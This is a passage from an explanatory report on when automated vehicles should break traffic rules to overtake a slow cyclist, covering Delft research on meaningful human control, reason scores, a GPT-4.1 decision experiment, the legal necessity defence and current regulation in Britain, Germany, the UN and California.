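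Human practice is therefore better evidence of what other road users expect, and of which rules need an exception, than of how much risk is acceptable. An AV that copied the median manoeuvre for overtaking cyclists in Michigan would cross the centre line by 75 centimetres when the oncoming lane was empty. If a car were coming, the AV would still pass, but it would cross the line by only 13 centimetres and share the narrow lane with the cyclist. Drivers commonly do both, but a cyclist has good reason to welcome the first manoeuvre and object to the second.

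## Can an automated vehicle be made to respond to human reasons?

An AV could respond to the reasons for a manoeuvre instead of copying what human drivers do, and a group at Delft University of Technology has tried this approach. Such a vehicle might cross a line to make room for a cyclist without also imitating drivers' impatient behaviour.

### Control without a hand on the wheel

The Delft work uses the concept of "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate about automated weapons. Critics called for such control because they feared that a machine might kill civilians and leave nobody to answer for it. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed this demand into a theory with two conditions. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them. The tracking condition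 requires an automated system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires responsibility for that behaviour to lead back to at least one person.

A driverless taxi could meet both conditions if it responded to the right reasons and its makers knew what they were responsible for. Even with a driver, a car can fail both. Drivers of partly automated cars remain legally responsible while having less and less to do, and research cited by George and colleagues finds that this makes them less watchful and slower to react.

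Tracking human reasons also differs from obeying the passenger. The passenger's wish to pass the cyclist is close to the action. The road authority's reason for painting the line is more distant, since it dates from years earlier and concerns everyone who uses the road. The theory counts both as human reasons, and a vehicle that always did what its passenger wanted would ignore the road authority's reason.

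One way to check for tracking is to change the reasons and see whether the behaviour changes too. If the oncoming lane fills with traffic, the case for overtaking disappears and the car should wait. A car that treats the line as a hard constraint waits whether the lane is full or empty, so it responds to the rule rather than to the danger that justified it.

The tracking condition does not determine which reason should take priority when reasons conflict, as they do when the AV is behind the cyclist, so the Delft group asked people who work on AVs.

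### Eighteen experts and thirteen kinds of reason

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 12 academics and 6 people from industry, all but one based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The interviewer first asked what an AV should consider when planning any manoeuvre, and why. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories. Ten apply to almost any AV: safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort, fairness, environmental impact, social appropriateness, cultural adaptation, public acceptance and interaction with other road users. The other three are continuous control, vigilance and the handover of control, and the last two matter mostly when a human driver may have to take over.

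The experts often disagreed about what a category required. Several treated the traffic code as a moral baseline. One said that stopping at a red light on an empty road shows respect for what society expects. Another thought an AV should depart from the speed limit to match surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. But that expert also wanted AVs to obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers habitually ignore it.

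No new category appeared after the fourteenth interview, which suggests that the list covers most of what similar experts would mention. The researchers also assigned each reason to a level, from broad norms down to moment-by-moment control. These assignments are less reliable, because before discussing their differences, the coders agreed on strategic and operational reasons little more often than expected by chance.

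The interviewer then showed a video of the cyclist case. The passenger will be on time for the meeting if the car keeps its current speed, but the cyclist ahead is riding at half that speed. There is no passing zone in sight, and the opposite lane is empty.

The experts made two main predictions about what would happen next. Some expected the AV to follow, because its makers would have programmed it to obey the line or avoid a risky manoeuvre. Others expected it to overtake, but five of them described a human driver taking over to do so. A prediction that the car "will overtake" could therefore mean that the software would not overtake and that the person inside would lose patience and take over.

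Some experts also said what the AV should do. Only the legal specialist said it should stay behind the cyclist. The paper names six who said it should overtake. Besides the passenger's meeting, their reasons included the cyclist's stress, frustrated drivers behind, emissions, and the risks of disrupting traffic. Experts cited safety as a reason both to wait and to overtake. One expected the AV to wait because overtaking was risky, while another wanted it to overtake because holding up traffic was risky.

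The experts volunteered these opinions, since the questions at this stage were about what would happen and why. Six to one is a clear lean towards overtaking, but the paper doesn't report the other eleven experts' views on that point.

### Whose reasons come first?

The interviewer next asked the experts to rank three people's aims. The passenger wants to get to the office on time, the cyclist wants a safe distance from the car, and the road policymaker wants everyone to stay in their lanes for safety. Seventeen experts answered:

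| Whose aim | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The eighteenth declined, arguing that ranking people's preferences was inappropriate and that the decision should rest on legal and safety obligations. Those who put the cyclist first mostly pointed to the cyclist's lack of protection, while those who put the policymaker first said that rules keep traffic safe and predictable for everyone.

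Suryana and colleagues derive an order of priorities from the rankings and open answers. The safety of vulnerable road users comes first. Wider road safety and regulation come next, though an AV may depart from a rule when following it would undermine something more important. Comfort, efficiency and other considerations count only when they don't compromise safety.

If the car applies this order strictly in the running example, it chooses WIDE PASS, because the cyclist's expected harm is 0.6 with a wide pass and 0.9 with a car close behind. If the planner treats that difference as negligible, regulation comes next and the car follows the cyclist. In either case, the passenger's 55 seconds cannot justify crossing the line, because the passenger comes last.

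The case for overtaking then depends on the harm of close following, which the car could reduce by dropping back. Once it has dropped back, the published order seems to favour waiting, which only one expert recommended. The experts who wanted to overtake could reply that a slow car also endangers the traffic behind it, but that depends on the road, and nobody in the study measured it.

An earlier version of the paper was more permissive. In it, Suryana and colleagues concluded that an AV should favour pragmatic action when strict compliance hindered comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, as long as it fully maintained safety. Under that wording, saving the passenger a minute could justify departing from strict compliance. Both versions use the same interviews, so the difference comes from the analysis, which in the final version includes the rankings.

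The interviewer also asked the experts to rank three manoeuvres: staying behind, overtaking within the lane and overtaking in the opposite lane. These are close to FOLLOW, CLOSE PASS and WIDE PASS, so the answers would be the most direct evidence of what the experts wanted, but the published analysis ends with the previous question and does not include them.

### Turning reasons into scores

Suryana and colleagues gave each of three stakeholders a reason score, from 0 to 1, for how well the car's behaviour satisfies that person's reasons. While the car is moving, supervisor software that runs alongside the planner calculates the scores at every step. If any score falls below 0.7, the supervisor makes the planner search for a new trajectory.

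Each score starts at 1 and shrinks exponentially once the car passes a limit:

$$R_{\text{policymaker}} = e^{-k\,x}$$

$$R_{\text{cyclist}} = e^{-k\,(8 - d)} \cdot e^{-k\,(t_{8} - 5)}$$

$$R_{\text{driver}} = e^{-k\,(t_{12} - 10)}$$

Here $x$ is how far the car is over the centre line and $d$ is its distance from the cyclist, both in metres. The times $t_8$ and $t_{12}$ are how many seconds the car has spent within 8 and 12 metres of the cyclist, respectively. Each factor equals 1 until the car passes its limit. The limits are the centre line for the policymaker, 8 metres and 5 seconds for the cyclist, and 10 seconds for the driver (the person in the AV). The time factors also return to 1 whenever the car is outside the relevant distance.

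The constant $k$ sets how fast a score falls, and the simulation used 0.2 for all of them. A single factor therefore reaches the threshold when

$$e^{-0.2\,x} = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{\ln(1/0.7)}{0.2} \approx 1.78$$

The supervisor uses the same value of $k$ for metres and seconds, so it treats a car 1.78 metres over the line like one that has kept its driver waiting 1.78 seconds too long. Nothing in the interviews supports that equivalence. Engineers can set a different $k$ for each factor, but they would then be deciding how to weigh people's interests against each other, just as they do when they set the weights in a cost function.

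The running example shows what the formulas reward. Suppose CLOSE PASS leaves the cyclist half a metre and WIDE PASS, which moves 1.5 metres further over, leaves 2 metres. At the worst moment of each manoeuvre, the scores are:

| Option | Policymaker | Cyclist | Driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLLOW, 10 m behind | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| FOLLOW, 13 m behind | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
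| WIDE PASS | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| CLOSE PASS | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Oddly, the car in the second row, which trails the cyclist at 13 metres, gets a perfect score from all three people even if it stays there for an hour and the passenger misses the meeting. The driver's formula counts only time spent close behind the cyclist, so it measures delay well only if the car follows closely.

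Overtaking has the opposite problem. The car must stay more than 6.2 metres from the cyclist to keep the cyclist's score above 0.7, and it can't pass at that distance on an ordinary two-lane road. Every overtake there therefore fails the cyclist's threshold, and the supervisor, applied literally, would call for another plan mid-pass.

The formulas also leave out the oncoming driver, who bears 0.8 of the 2.0 units of expected harm in WIDE PASS. The planner still has to avoid collisions, but no score represents that driver's reasons. The policymaker's score can't represent them because it depends only on the car's position, so it is the same whether the lane is empty or a van is approaching.

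The word "reason" also has different meanings in the two strands of the work. In the interview study, a reason is a consideration that justifies an action. The driver's score models growing impatience, which may explain the decision to overtake without justifying it. A supervisor that responds to impatience tracks what people want, and the experts ranked the passenger's wish last.

### From 35 seconds to 18

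Suryana and colleagues tested the supervisor in one simulated scene, a narrow two-way road with a cyclist ahead. Without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing and speeding up, and reached its goal in 35 seconds. The driver's score fell to zero by the end.

With the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist in the same way until the driver's score dropped below 0.7. The paper puts this at 11.5 seconds, although by the formula it can't happen before 11.8 seconds. The supervisor then triggered a new search. The planner normally applies a very high penalty to areas that traffic rules forbid, but it can lower that penalty temporarily after a trigger. On the new trajectory, the car crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist, returned to its lane and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dipped during the pass and then recovered.

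The simulation shows that the parts work together and engineers can add such a supervisor without rebuilding the planner or the controller. It also produces a record, so an engineer reviewing this run could see that the driver's score prompted the change and that the change lowered the policymaker's score.

It is much weaker evidence that overtaking was right. A car that passes a slow cyclist will arrive sooner than one that doesn't. The researchers took the time and distance limits from studies of cyclists and drivers, but they themselves chose the 0.7 threshold and the steepness of the curves. A lower threshold would have made the car wait longer, and a higher one would have triggered more replanning.

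The supervisor also doesn't weigh reasons against each other. It raises an alarm when any score is low, and the planner's costs then determine what the car does. If engineers keep the cost of crossing the line high after the alarm, the car may stay where it is, and if they lower it, the car will probably cross. Suryana and colleagues say that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between values, and they leave the choice among alternatives to later work. They also note that a threshold leaves out much of what drivers consider, such as whether a hill hides the road ahead.

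### Choosing among the alternatives

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, take up that choice. Their method scores whole trajectories after the supervisor has raised the alarm. It averages each person's score over the manoeuvre and combines the results:

$$S(T) = B(w)\,\sum_{i} w_i\,S_i(T)$$

$S_i(T)$ is person $i$'s average score for trajectory $T$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The balance function $B(w)$ equals 1 when everyone has the same weight, falls as the weights become more unequal, and reaches 0 if anyone's weight is 0. The researchers included it because a system that completely ignored a relevant person would fail the tracking condition.

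They compared four trajectories for a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 kilometres per hour with no oncoming traffic. In one, the car followed the cyclist, and in the other three it overtook with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and following scored lowest.

That result should worry a cyclist, and the shape of the curves probably explains it. Each score falls exponentially, steeply just past its limit and more gradually further on. A passing car is already far inside the cyclist's 8 metres, where another metre changes the cyclist's score little, but it has only just crossed the line, where each metre lowers the policymaker's score more. In the table above, moving from CLOSE PASS to WIDE PASS raises the cyclist's score by 0.08 and lowers the policymaker's by 0.26, so adding up such scores with equal weights favours the close pass.

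The best trajectory depended on the weights. Heavy weight on the policymaker favoured following, and heavy weight on the cyclist favoured the large gap. In some places a small change in the weights switched the choice abruptly. The researchers conclude that no trajectory is best under all weightings, and they don't say which weights an AV should use. The interviews suggest putting the most weight on the cyclist, but a ranking isn't enough to determine how much.

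The balance function gives a neglected person less protection than it seems to. It depends only on the weights, so once they are set, it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number and can't change which one wins. If the driver has a weight of 0.98 and the other two people have 0.01 each, all the scores shrink, but the driver's preferred trajectory still scores highest. The function can, however, help an engineer or regulator reject a lopsided set of weights before they are put in the car.

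The method may be more useful for inspection than for driving. Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could score a vehicle's planned trajectories without seeing the company's source code, and could infer the weights that would explain a choice. They acknowledge that their formulas may misrepresent people's reasons. A police officer, for example, may see a car over the line as illegal whether it is 10 centimetres over or a metre.

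### Do people feel that the car responds to them?

George and colleagues tested the driver's role in this in a simulator. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, all from the university's student and research community, steered a virtual car past slower traffic on a two-lane road at 50 kilometres per hour. Software controlled the speed and helped with the steering. In every automated trial, the software also failed without warning, steering the car toward a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened.

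In one mode, the driver and the software applied force to the steering wheel at the same time. In the other, the software stopped applying force when the driver pushed hard enough. After each trial, the drivers rated statements about, for example, whether the car had understood their intentions.

The more a driver and the software pushed the wheel in opposite directions, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. A car could measure this conflict as it drives, so the conflict might serve as a warning that the tracking condition is failing for the driver. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, drivers who reacted faster felt less in control.

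The sample was small and uniform, and the researchers treat the findings as preliminary. The study also asked only drivers for their views. A driver might rate a car highly for yielding smoothly to every push on the wheel, even if the car frightened the cyclist, whose reasons count just as much under the tracking condition.

### Giving the reasons to a language model

The Delft scoring methods need a planned trajectory and a formula for every reason. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, needs neither. Researchers increasingly use such models to interpret traffic scenes, recommend actions and explain them. An engineer can state the human reasons in ordinary words for the model to apply.

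It is hard to know whether the reasons affect a model's decision. Language models can produce a plausible explanation that had little to do with the answer, so even if a model mentions the cyclist's comfort, that comfort may not have affected its decision. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, look at decisions instead of explanations. They give a model the same scene with and without a list of reasons, then change facts about the scene to see which ones affect its choice.

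The model received a dashboard view from a driving simulator and a written description. The cyclist was 10 metres ahead at 13 kilometres per hour, the car had been following the cyclist for 24 seconds, and crossing the line was illegal. The model had to choose between staying behind and overtaking. The reasons were written as a policy based on the thirteen interview categories, which always put avoiding physical harm first and gave principles for weighing the rest.

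The researchers tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These models were already old when the study appeared in February 2026. GPT-5.2 was available, but the team left out newer models because of cost and access. With the opposite lane empty and nobody behind, the models chose to overtake this often in 30 runs:

| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
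| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, thinking step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, comparing both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the list of reasons, the models never overtook the cyclist, even when told to think step by step or compare the options, so the list did change the decision. It is less clear that the models weighed the reasons as a person would. All thirteen reasons always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. It also had no comparison policy, such as one that put the traffic code above everything except physical harm. Under such a policy, a model that responded to the reasons should have gone back to following the cyclist.

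Suryana and colleagues count overtaking as agreement with the experts and write that a clear majority of them recommended it. However, the interview paper identifies only six of the eighteen experts as recommending it. Overtaking in an empty lane is still the better reading of what those experts wanted, but it is less certain than the scoring implies.

### An oncoming car and a few sentences

The researchers next varied the scene and the length of the explanation that GPT-4.1 could write. These are the numbers of overtakes in 30 runs, all with the reasons included:

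| Scene | Short, step by step | Short, comparing options | Unlimited, step by step | Unlimited, comparing options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lane | 29 | 29 | 15 | 23 |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 s away | 0 | 0 | 9 | 28 |
| Empty lane, car behind | 3 | 1 | 5 | 12 |

The near-perfect result in the empty lane depended on limiting the model to short explanations. With no length limit, the model overtook in only half to three-quarters of the runs.

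Suryana and colleagues chose the option-comparing instructions for the rest of the study, partly because the model overtook in 28 of 30 runs with a car approaching, which they describe as strong alignment with expert judgement. But the experts had judged a scene in which the opposite lane was empty, and some of them made that a condition for overtaking, so the interviews don't support overtaking towards an oncoming car. The manoeuvre may still be defensible, because many human drivers accept gaps shorter than the 8.5 seconds available.

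By that standard, the short explanations did better in the first two scenes, because the model overtook when the lane was empty and waited when it wasn't. They did badly in the third, where adding a car behind cut overtakes from 29 to 3 or fewer, even though several experts had mentioned frustrated drivers behind as a reason to overtake.

The last part of the study used only the scene with the oncoming car. The researchers varied five things and ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times, for 3,600 decisions in all. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

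$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.953 + 3.015\,T + 1.330\,B - 0.872\,U - 0.049\,F - 4.184\,L$$

Here $p$ is the probability of overtaking. $T$ is the TTC with the oncoming car, scaled so that 0 means 1.7 seconds and 1 means 8.5 seconds. $B$ is 1 if there is a car behind, $U$ is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and $L$ is 1 if the explanation must be short. $F$ is the time spent following, scaled from 12 seconds to 24. Changing one factor at a time gives these predictions:

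| Condition | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| All factors at 0 | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 s away | 74.3% |
| Car behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| Following for 24 s | 11.9% |
| Short explanation | 0.2% |

The effect of the oncoming car makes sense, since a larger gap is a good reason to be more willing to pass, but the effect of a car behind is harder to interpret. Suryana and colleagues compare it to the social pressure human drivers feel, yet in the empty-lane scene a car behind made the same model less likely to overtake. The model doesn't seem to be tracking reasons sensibly if a car behind makes it more inclined to pass when passing is dangerous and less inclined when the road is clear.

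Telling the model that the passenger was in a hurry made it overtake less. An AV that ignored the passenger's schedule would fit the experts' ranking fairly well, but it isn't obvious why a hurried passenger should make the car less likely to overtake. The model may have treated the mention of hurry as a warning sign. The study can't confirm this, because it measured only decisions.

The model received a policy that mentioned comfort and efficiency, but its decisions in this scene did not detectably change when the vehicle had followed the cyclist for 24 seconds instead of 12. A longer following time supposedly strengthens both reasons, since cyclist discomfort and driver frustration grow with it. Following time also triggered the overtake in the supervision framework.

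The length of the explanation has the largest coefficient. Even with the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, the regression predicts that asking for a short explanation cuts the chance of overtaking from 74 percent to about 4 percent. Having to explain themselves briefly would not change a person's mind about whether to pass a cyclist. This is the study's strongest evidence that the model fails to track human reasons, although it applies to one old model in one scene.

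Long explanations are also too slow for this use. They took 17 to 20 seconds in the scenes above, and a car 8.5 seconds away would have passed by then. Short ones took about 4 to 6 seconds, which is fast enough while the AV waits behind a cyclist but not in an emergency.

The researchers therefore used short explanations when they connected the model to a moving car in the simulator. The car kept to the cyclist's speed while it waited for an answer. It queried the model twice, and could do so a third time to break a tie. It overtook when the lane was empty and stayed behind the cyclist when a car was coming. Most of the experts would probably have wanted this in both scenes, but the team didn't report a moving test with a car behind, the situation where the short answers had gone wrong.

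## When may an automated vehicle break a traffic rule?

Legislators wrote traffic codes for human drivers and left room for judgment. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model text that American states adapt, tells drivers to stay in one lane "as nearly as practicable" and to keep a "reasonable and prudent" distance from the vehicle ahead. British law punishes driving without due care, judged against what a competent and careful driver would have done. Engineers programming an automated vehicle have to turn each of these phrases into a number or a test.

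Other rules are strict in law but loosely enforced. In Britain, a court can convict a driver of speeding without proof of intent. But *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) points out that police seldom see small violations and often give only a warning when they do. An AV records its own speed and position, so all its violations leave evidence. Authorities would have to either prosecute far more cases or openly tolerate some violations. A company whose software crossed double lines also couldn't blame a momentary lapse, since it would have made the choice in advance for every car it sold.

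### Breaking a rule to prevent a crash

The law excuses some violations in emergencies. Driving on the pavement is an offence in Britain unless the driver proves that it was to save a life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. American courts recognise a broader defence called necessity, in which the defendant admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative.

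*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) sets out Florida's version of the necessity defense. The defendant must have reasonably believed that there was a real and imminent danger of significant harm, and must not have caused that danger intentionally. Breaking the law must have been the only reasonable way to avoid the danger, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused.

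Overtaking the cyclist to save a minute fails this test, because nobody is in imminent danger and the car can reasonably wait instead. The cyclist's stress doesn't change this, since the car can drop back. If the cyclist fell and the car could avoid a collision only by using the empty oncoming lane, the defence would probably succeed. In Texas, the driver might not need the defence. The state's highest criminal court wrote in *Leming v. Texas* that leaving a lane is not an offence when it is a prudent way to avoid a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

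The necessity defence is an awkward basis for software because a judge or jury applies it after the event, to one person's beliefs at the time, whereas an engineer has to decide beforehand which situations qualify. The defence might also fail if the car helped create the danger, for instance by following too closely. D'Amato and colleagues sensibly reply that the car should still avoid the injury, even if a court later finds it at fault.

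*Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (Santoni de Sio, 2017) applies the doctrine to crash dilemmas, starting from the principles that Anglo-American courts use in other emergencies. The doctrine offers less help with everyday dilemmas, which rarely involve an emergency.

### Putting the duty of care first

D'Amato and colleagues, a group from Ford and Stanford that includes Gerdes, develop a fuller set of principles based on necessity. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that the project began with the question of whether Ford's policy of always following the law should apply to automated driving. The group treats traffic law as a social contract in which each road user owes the others a duty of care. In their view, an AV's priorities should be, in order, to maintain that duty to everyone, avoid harm, and follow the traffic code.

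Engineers can express the principles as distances around the car. The duty-of-care envelope is the smallest acceptable distance to another road user, and it varies with speed, road surface and whether the other person is in a vehicle. The collision envelope is the car's own outline plus a small margin for sensor error. The car may break the traffic code only if all of these conditions hold:

- It predicts that someone or something will enter the collision envelope.
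- No lawful manoeuvre would prevent the collision.
- The violation would not bring anyone else inside the duty-of-care envelope.
- The car can return to lawful driving, or reach a safe state, by the end of the planned trajectory.

In the group's main example, a pedestrian suddenly steps in front of an AV on a road with a double yellow line, and braking alone won't prevent a collision. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If another vehicle is in that lane, the car brakes as hard as it can and stays in its own lane, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

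This keeps the software from comparing the value of people's lives, and it doesn't draw a bystander into the crash. But the principles also forbid a swerve that would pass too close to the oncoming vehicle without hitting it. The pedestrian could die to preserve another driver's safety margin. A Florida jury comparing the two harms might well excuse that swerve, so the principles are stricter here than the law they draw on. D'Amato and colleagues recognise part of the problem and warn that an overly large envelope can remove useful escape routes.

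Under the principles, the car behind the cyclist should choose FOLLOW, because CLOSE PASS would bring the cyclist inside any sensible duty-of-care envelope and WIDE PASS would break an explicit rule when no collision is imminent. D'Amato and colleagues admit that strict compliance may slow traffic, and they advise developers who think a rule has no safety benefit to raise it with regulators.

An automated vehicle (AV) has more freedom where a rule requires interpretation. If a code bans entering the oncoming lane except to avoid a hazard or obstruction, an AV may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and drive round it when that is reasonably safe. A slow cyclist is less clearly an obstruction, since the cyclist is moving traffic with a right to use the lane.

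### Changing the rule

Legislators can also write the exception into the traffic code. D'Amato and colleagues argue that this works better if AVs obey the code strictly, because changing the code then directly changes how the cars behave. Human drivers may ignore the change.

Britain already has such an exception. Rule 129 of the Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid centre line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 miles per hour or less, if necessary and if the road is clear. The cyclist in the running example rides at about 8 miles per hour, so WIDE PASS would be legal on a clear British road. Ohio has a similar exception for overtaking any vehicle moving at less than half the speed limit, if the driver can see far enough ahead and can pass without speeding.

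In a German town, by contrast, the AV has to wait, because the solid line rules out WIDE PASS and the minimum passing distance of 1.5 metres rules out CLOSE PASS.

The British exception removes the conflict with the rule, but safety and time still conflict, so a planner that put minimizing total harm first would still wait.

A numerical limit suits software, but it creates a sharp boundary. If the cyclist sped up from 16 to 17 kilometres per hour, the same manoeuvre would become illegal, although its risks would hardly change. Engineers still have to decide how likely it must be that the road is clear before the car begins the manoeuvre. And a written exception covers only the situations legislators thought of.

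### A public formula for exceptions

Reed and his co-authors consider that last problem decisive. They argue that nobody can list every situation in which breaking a rule would be safer, and that an AV forbidden to break any rule may therefore cause avoidable harm.

Some of the evidence comes from a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which received 178 responses from companies, police forces, lawyers, members of the public and others. Some respondents opposed all speeding by automated vehicles (AVs), and some feared that any tolerance would become the real speed limit. Others would allow speeding briefly, such as to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived, and suggested limits of 5 or 10 seconds. A majority would let an AV mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would allow this at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass.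 Only about a third would allow mounting the kerb to keep traffic moving.

Reed and colleagues conclude that AVs need an ethical goal function, a formula for comparing the risks of obeying and breaking a rule. The car would break the rule when that was safer. An international body would design the framework, and each government would set its own values after public consultation and revise them as evidence came in. Manufacturers could still compete on comfort and driving style. Passengers could not change the ethical settings, because someone who chose to protect themselves at all costs might cause a pedestrian's death.

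The consultation supports the paper's account of the problem better than its proposed solution. People who disagree about mounting a kerb will probably also disagree about the weights in a formula. A goal function is a cost function with public approval, so few people can interpret the weights in either. A goal function could also make AVs harder to predict, because a cyclist can learn that cars must not cross a solid line but can't work out what a formula will make the car behind do. Reed and colleagues themselves stress predictability, and cite Goodall's finding that AVs were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven cars to be struck from behind.

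They also argue that software cannot learn ethical principles from examples and apply them to new situations. That claim is harder to defend now than in 2021 because language models can apply written principles to scenes they have not seen before, although they were erratic in the Delft experiments.

In the running example, a goal function that minimized total harm would also choose FOLLOW. Even Reed and colleagues, who are the most willing to let AVs break rules, therefore offer little support for crossing the line just to save a minute. They want safety to come before comfort and travel time.

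Reed, Houghton and colleagues later surveyed more than 2,000 members of the public and held two workshops about a self-driving bus (*Self-driving but guided by people*, 2023). Workshop participants strongly suggested that the bus must always obey the rules, but survey respondents wanted it to minimize harm when the choice was between injuring someone and breaking a rule. These results may be consistent if workshop participants were thinking of ordinary driving. There was also broad support for banning the bus from taking risks to save time.

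### What official texts require

No official text covered here fully ranks safety, progress and compliance:

| Text | Order it sets | Who answers for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| German law, 2021 | Human life first; rules before progress, unless a human supervisor approves a manoeuvre | The vehicle's keeper for injuries, without proof of fault; the supervisor for their own duties |
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Protecting people before all other benefits | Responsibility shifts from drivers to manufacturers, operators and public bodies |
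| British Act, 2024, and draft principles, 2026 | None stated; progress is not one of the principles | A regulated body, normally the company behind the system |
| UN rules, 2026 | Avoid causing collisions, then reduce severity; no stated order between rules and progress | The manufacturer for meeting the technical requirements; national law for the rest |
| European Commission expert group, 2020 | No increase in harm as a minimum; possible exceptions to rules | Advice only, with no legal force |
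| California's notices, 2026 | None | The manufacturer receives the notice |

Germany's law has the most specific procedure. If an AV could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself in a safe state and send information and a proposed manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. This would suit a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry at a solid line, but it wouldn't help the car behind the cyclist, because that car can lawfully continue at 13 kilometres per hour. The law also contains the ethics commission's ban on weighing lives by personal features.

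Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires a vehicle to be capable of travelling "safely and legally". Under the Act, a vehicle travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This definition allows for occasional errors, but it can't easily be read as permission to plan violations.

The draft safety principles in the UK government's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026) require AVs to follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, seek to minimize risk, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group. The document doesn't specify which principle takes priority when they conflict. The general standard is that of a careful and competent human driver. The government rejected a numerical safety target for now, partly because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one.

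If a company uses data on human driving to show that its vehicles are safe, the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". The company therefore couldn't justify illegal overtaking by showing that most drivers do it.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government expects the full legal framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). Under the Act, a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

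Governments adopted two versions of the UN rules at a vehicle standards forum in June 2026. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and it was not yet in force in early December. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The second, a global technical regulation, is for the parties to a separate agreement, which include the United States and China. According to the law firm Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy it into its own regulations.

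Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft of this second version, under which an automated system must not cause a collision and must aim to reduce the severity of any it can't avoid. The text sets no numerical limits, but manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The new rules also give countries a shared method for validating these systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

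The UN regulation addresses progress by requiring that an AV not disrupt traffic unreasonably. Under a British proposal for official guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), normal interaction is acceptable even if others have to adjust their speed, for example when an AV slows for traffic lights or waits to turn. Following a cyclist for a minute seems equally normal, but it would be harder to defend an AV that held up a long queue by not passing for ten kilometres.

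Cars that only assist a driver fall under separate rules. A text on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, requires such systems to be designed to follow national traffic rules when they start a manoeuvre themselves. When the driver starts it, the system only assists. A driver who told such a car to overtake across the line would therefore be making the decision and would normally be responsible for it.

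The European Commission's expert group went furthest towards allowing exceptions. In its 2020 report, the group called for careful consideration of when AVs might be allowed to break traffic rules, but it did not specify which exceptions to allow. Reed and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response to the report.

California had a more basic problem, because its police could not ticket a car with no driver. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants the permits, can use the notice as evidence, though the notice is not a fine. A company that programmed its cars to cross double lines to pass cyclists could expect a notice each time an officer saw a car do this.

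A violation can also count against a company in a claim for damages, where an injured person usually has to show only that a lack of reasonable care was more likely than not, a lower standard than in a criminal case. The company may reply that crossing the line was necessary, but it then has to explain why the car crossed, which could be difficult for end-to-end systems. Japan warned a UN working group in October 2026, in a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that investigators can see little of how such systems reach decisions and may struggle to find the cause of an accident.

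## What do vehicles on public roads do when rules and progress conflict?

Automated cars on public roads sometimes obey traffic rules too strictly, but many of the recalls and investigations since 2022 concern cars that went ahead when a rule required them to wait. Much of the research on everyday dilemmas starts from the problem of overly strict cars. Gerdes and Thornton worried that rigid rule-following would slow traffic, and the Delft group began its studies after a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist at a double line.

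A car may break a traffic rule because its designers accepted the trade-off, or because the software failed to detect a sign or misinterpreted the scene. A bystander can't tell which, and often the only evidence about the cause is the company's own account.

### A cyclist and a stop sign

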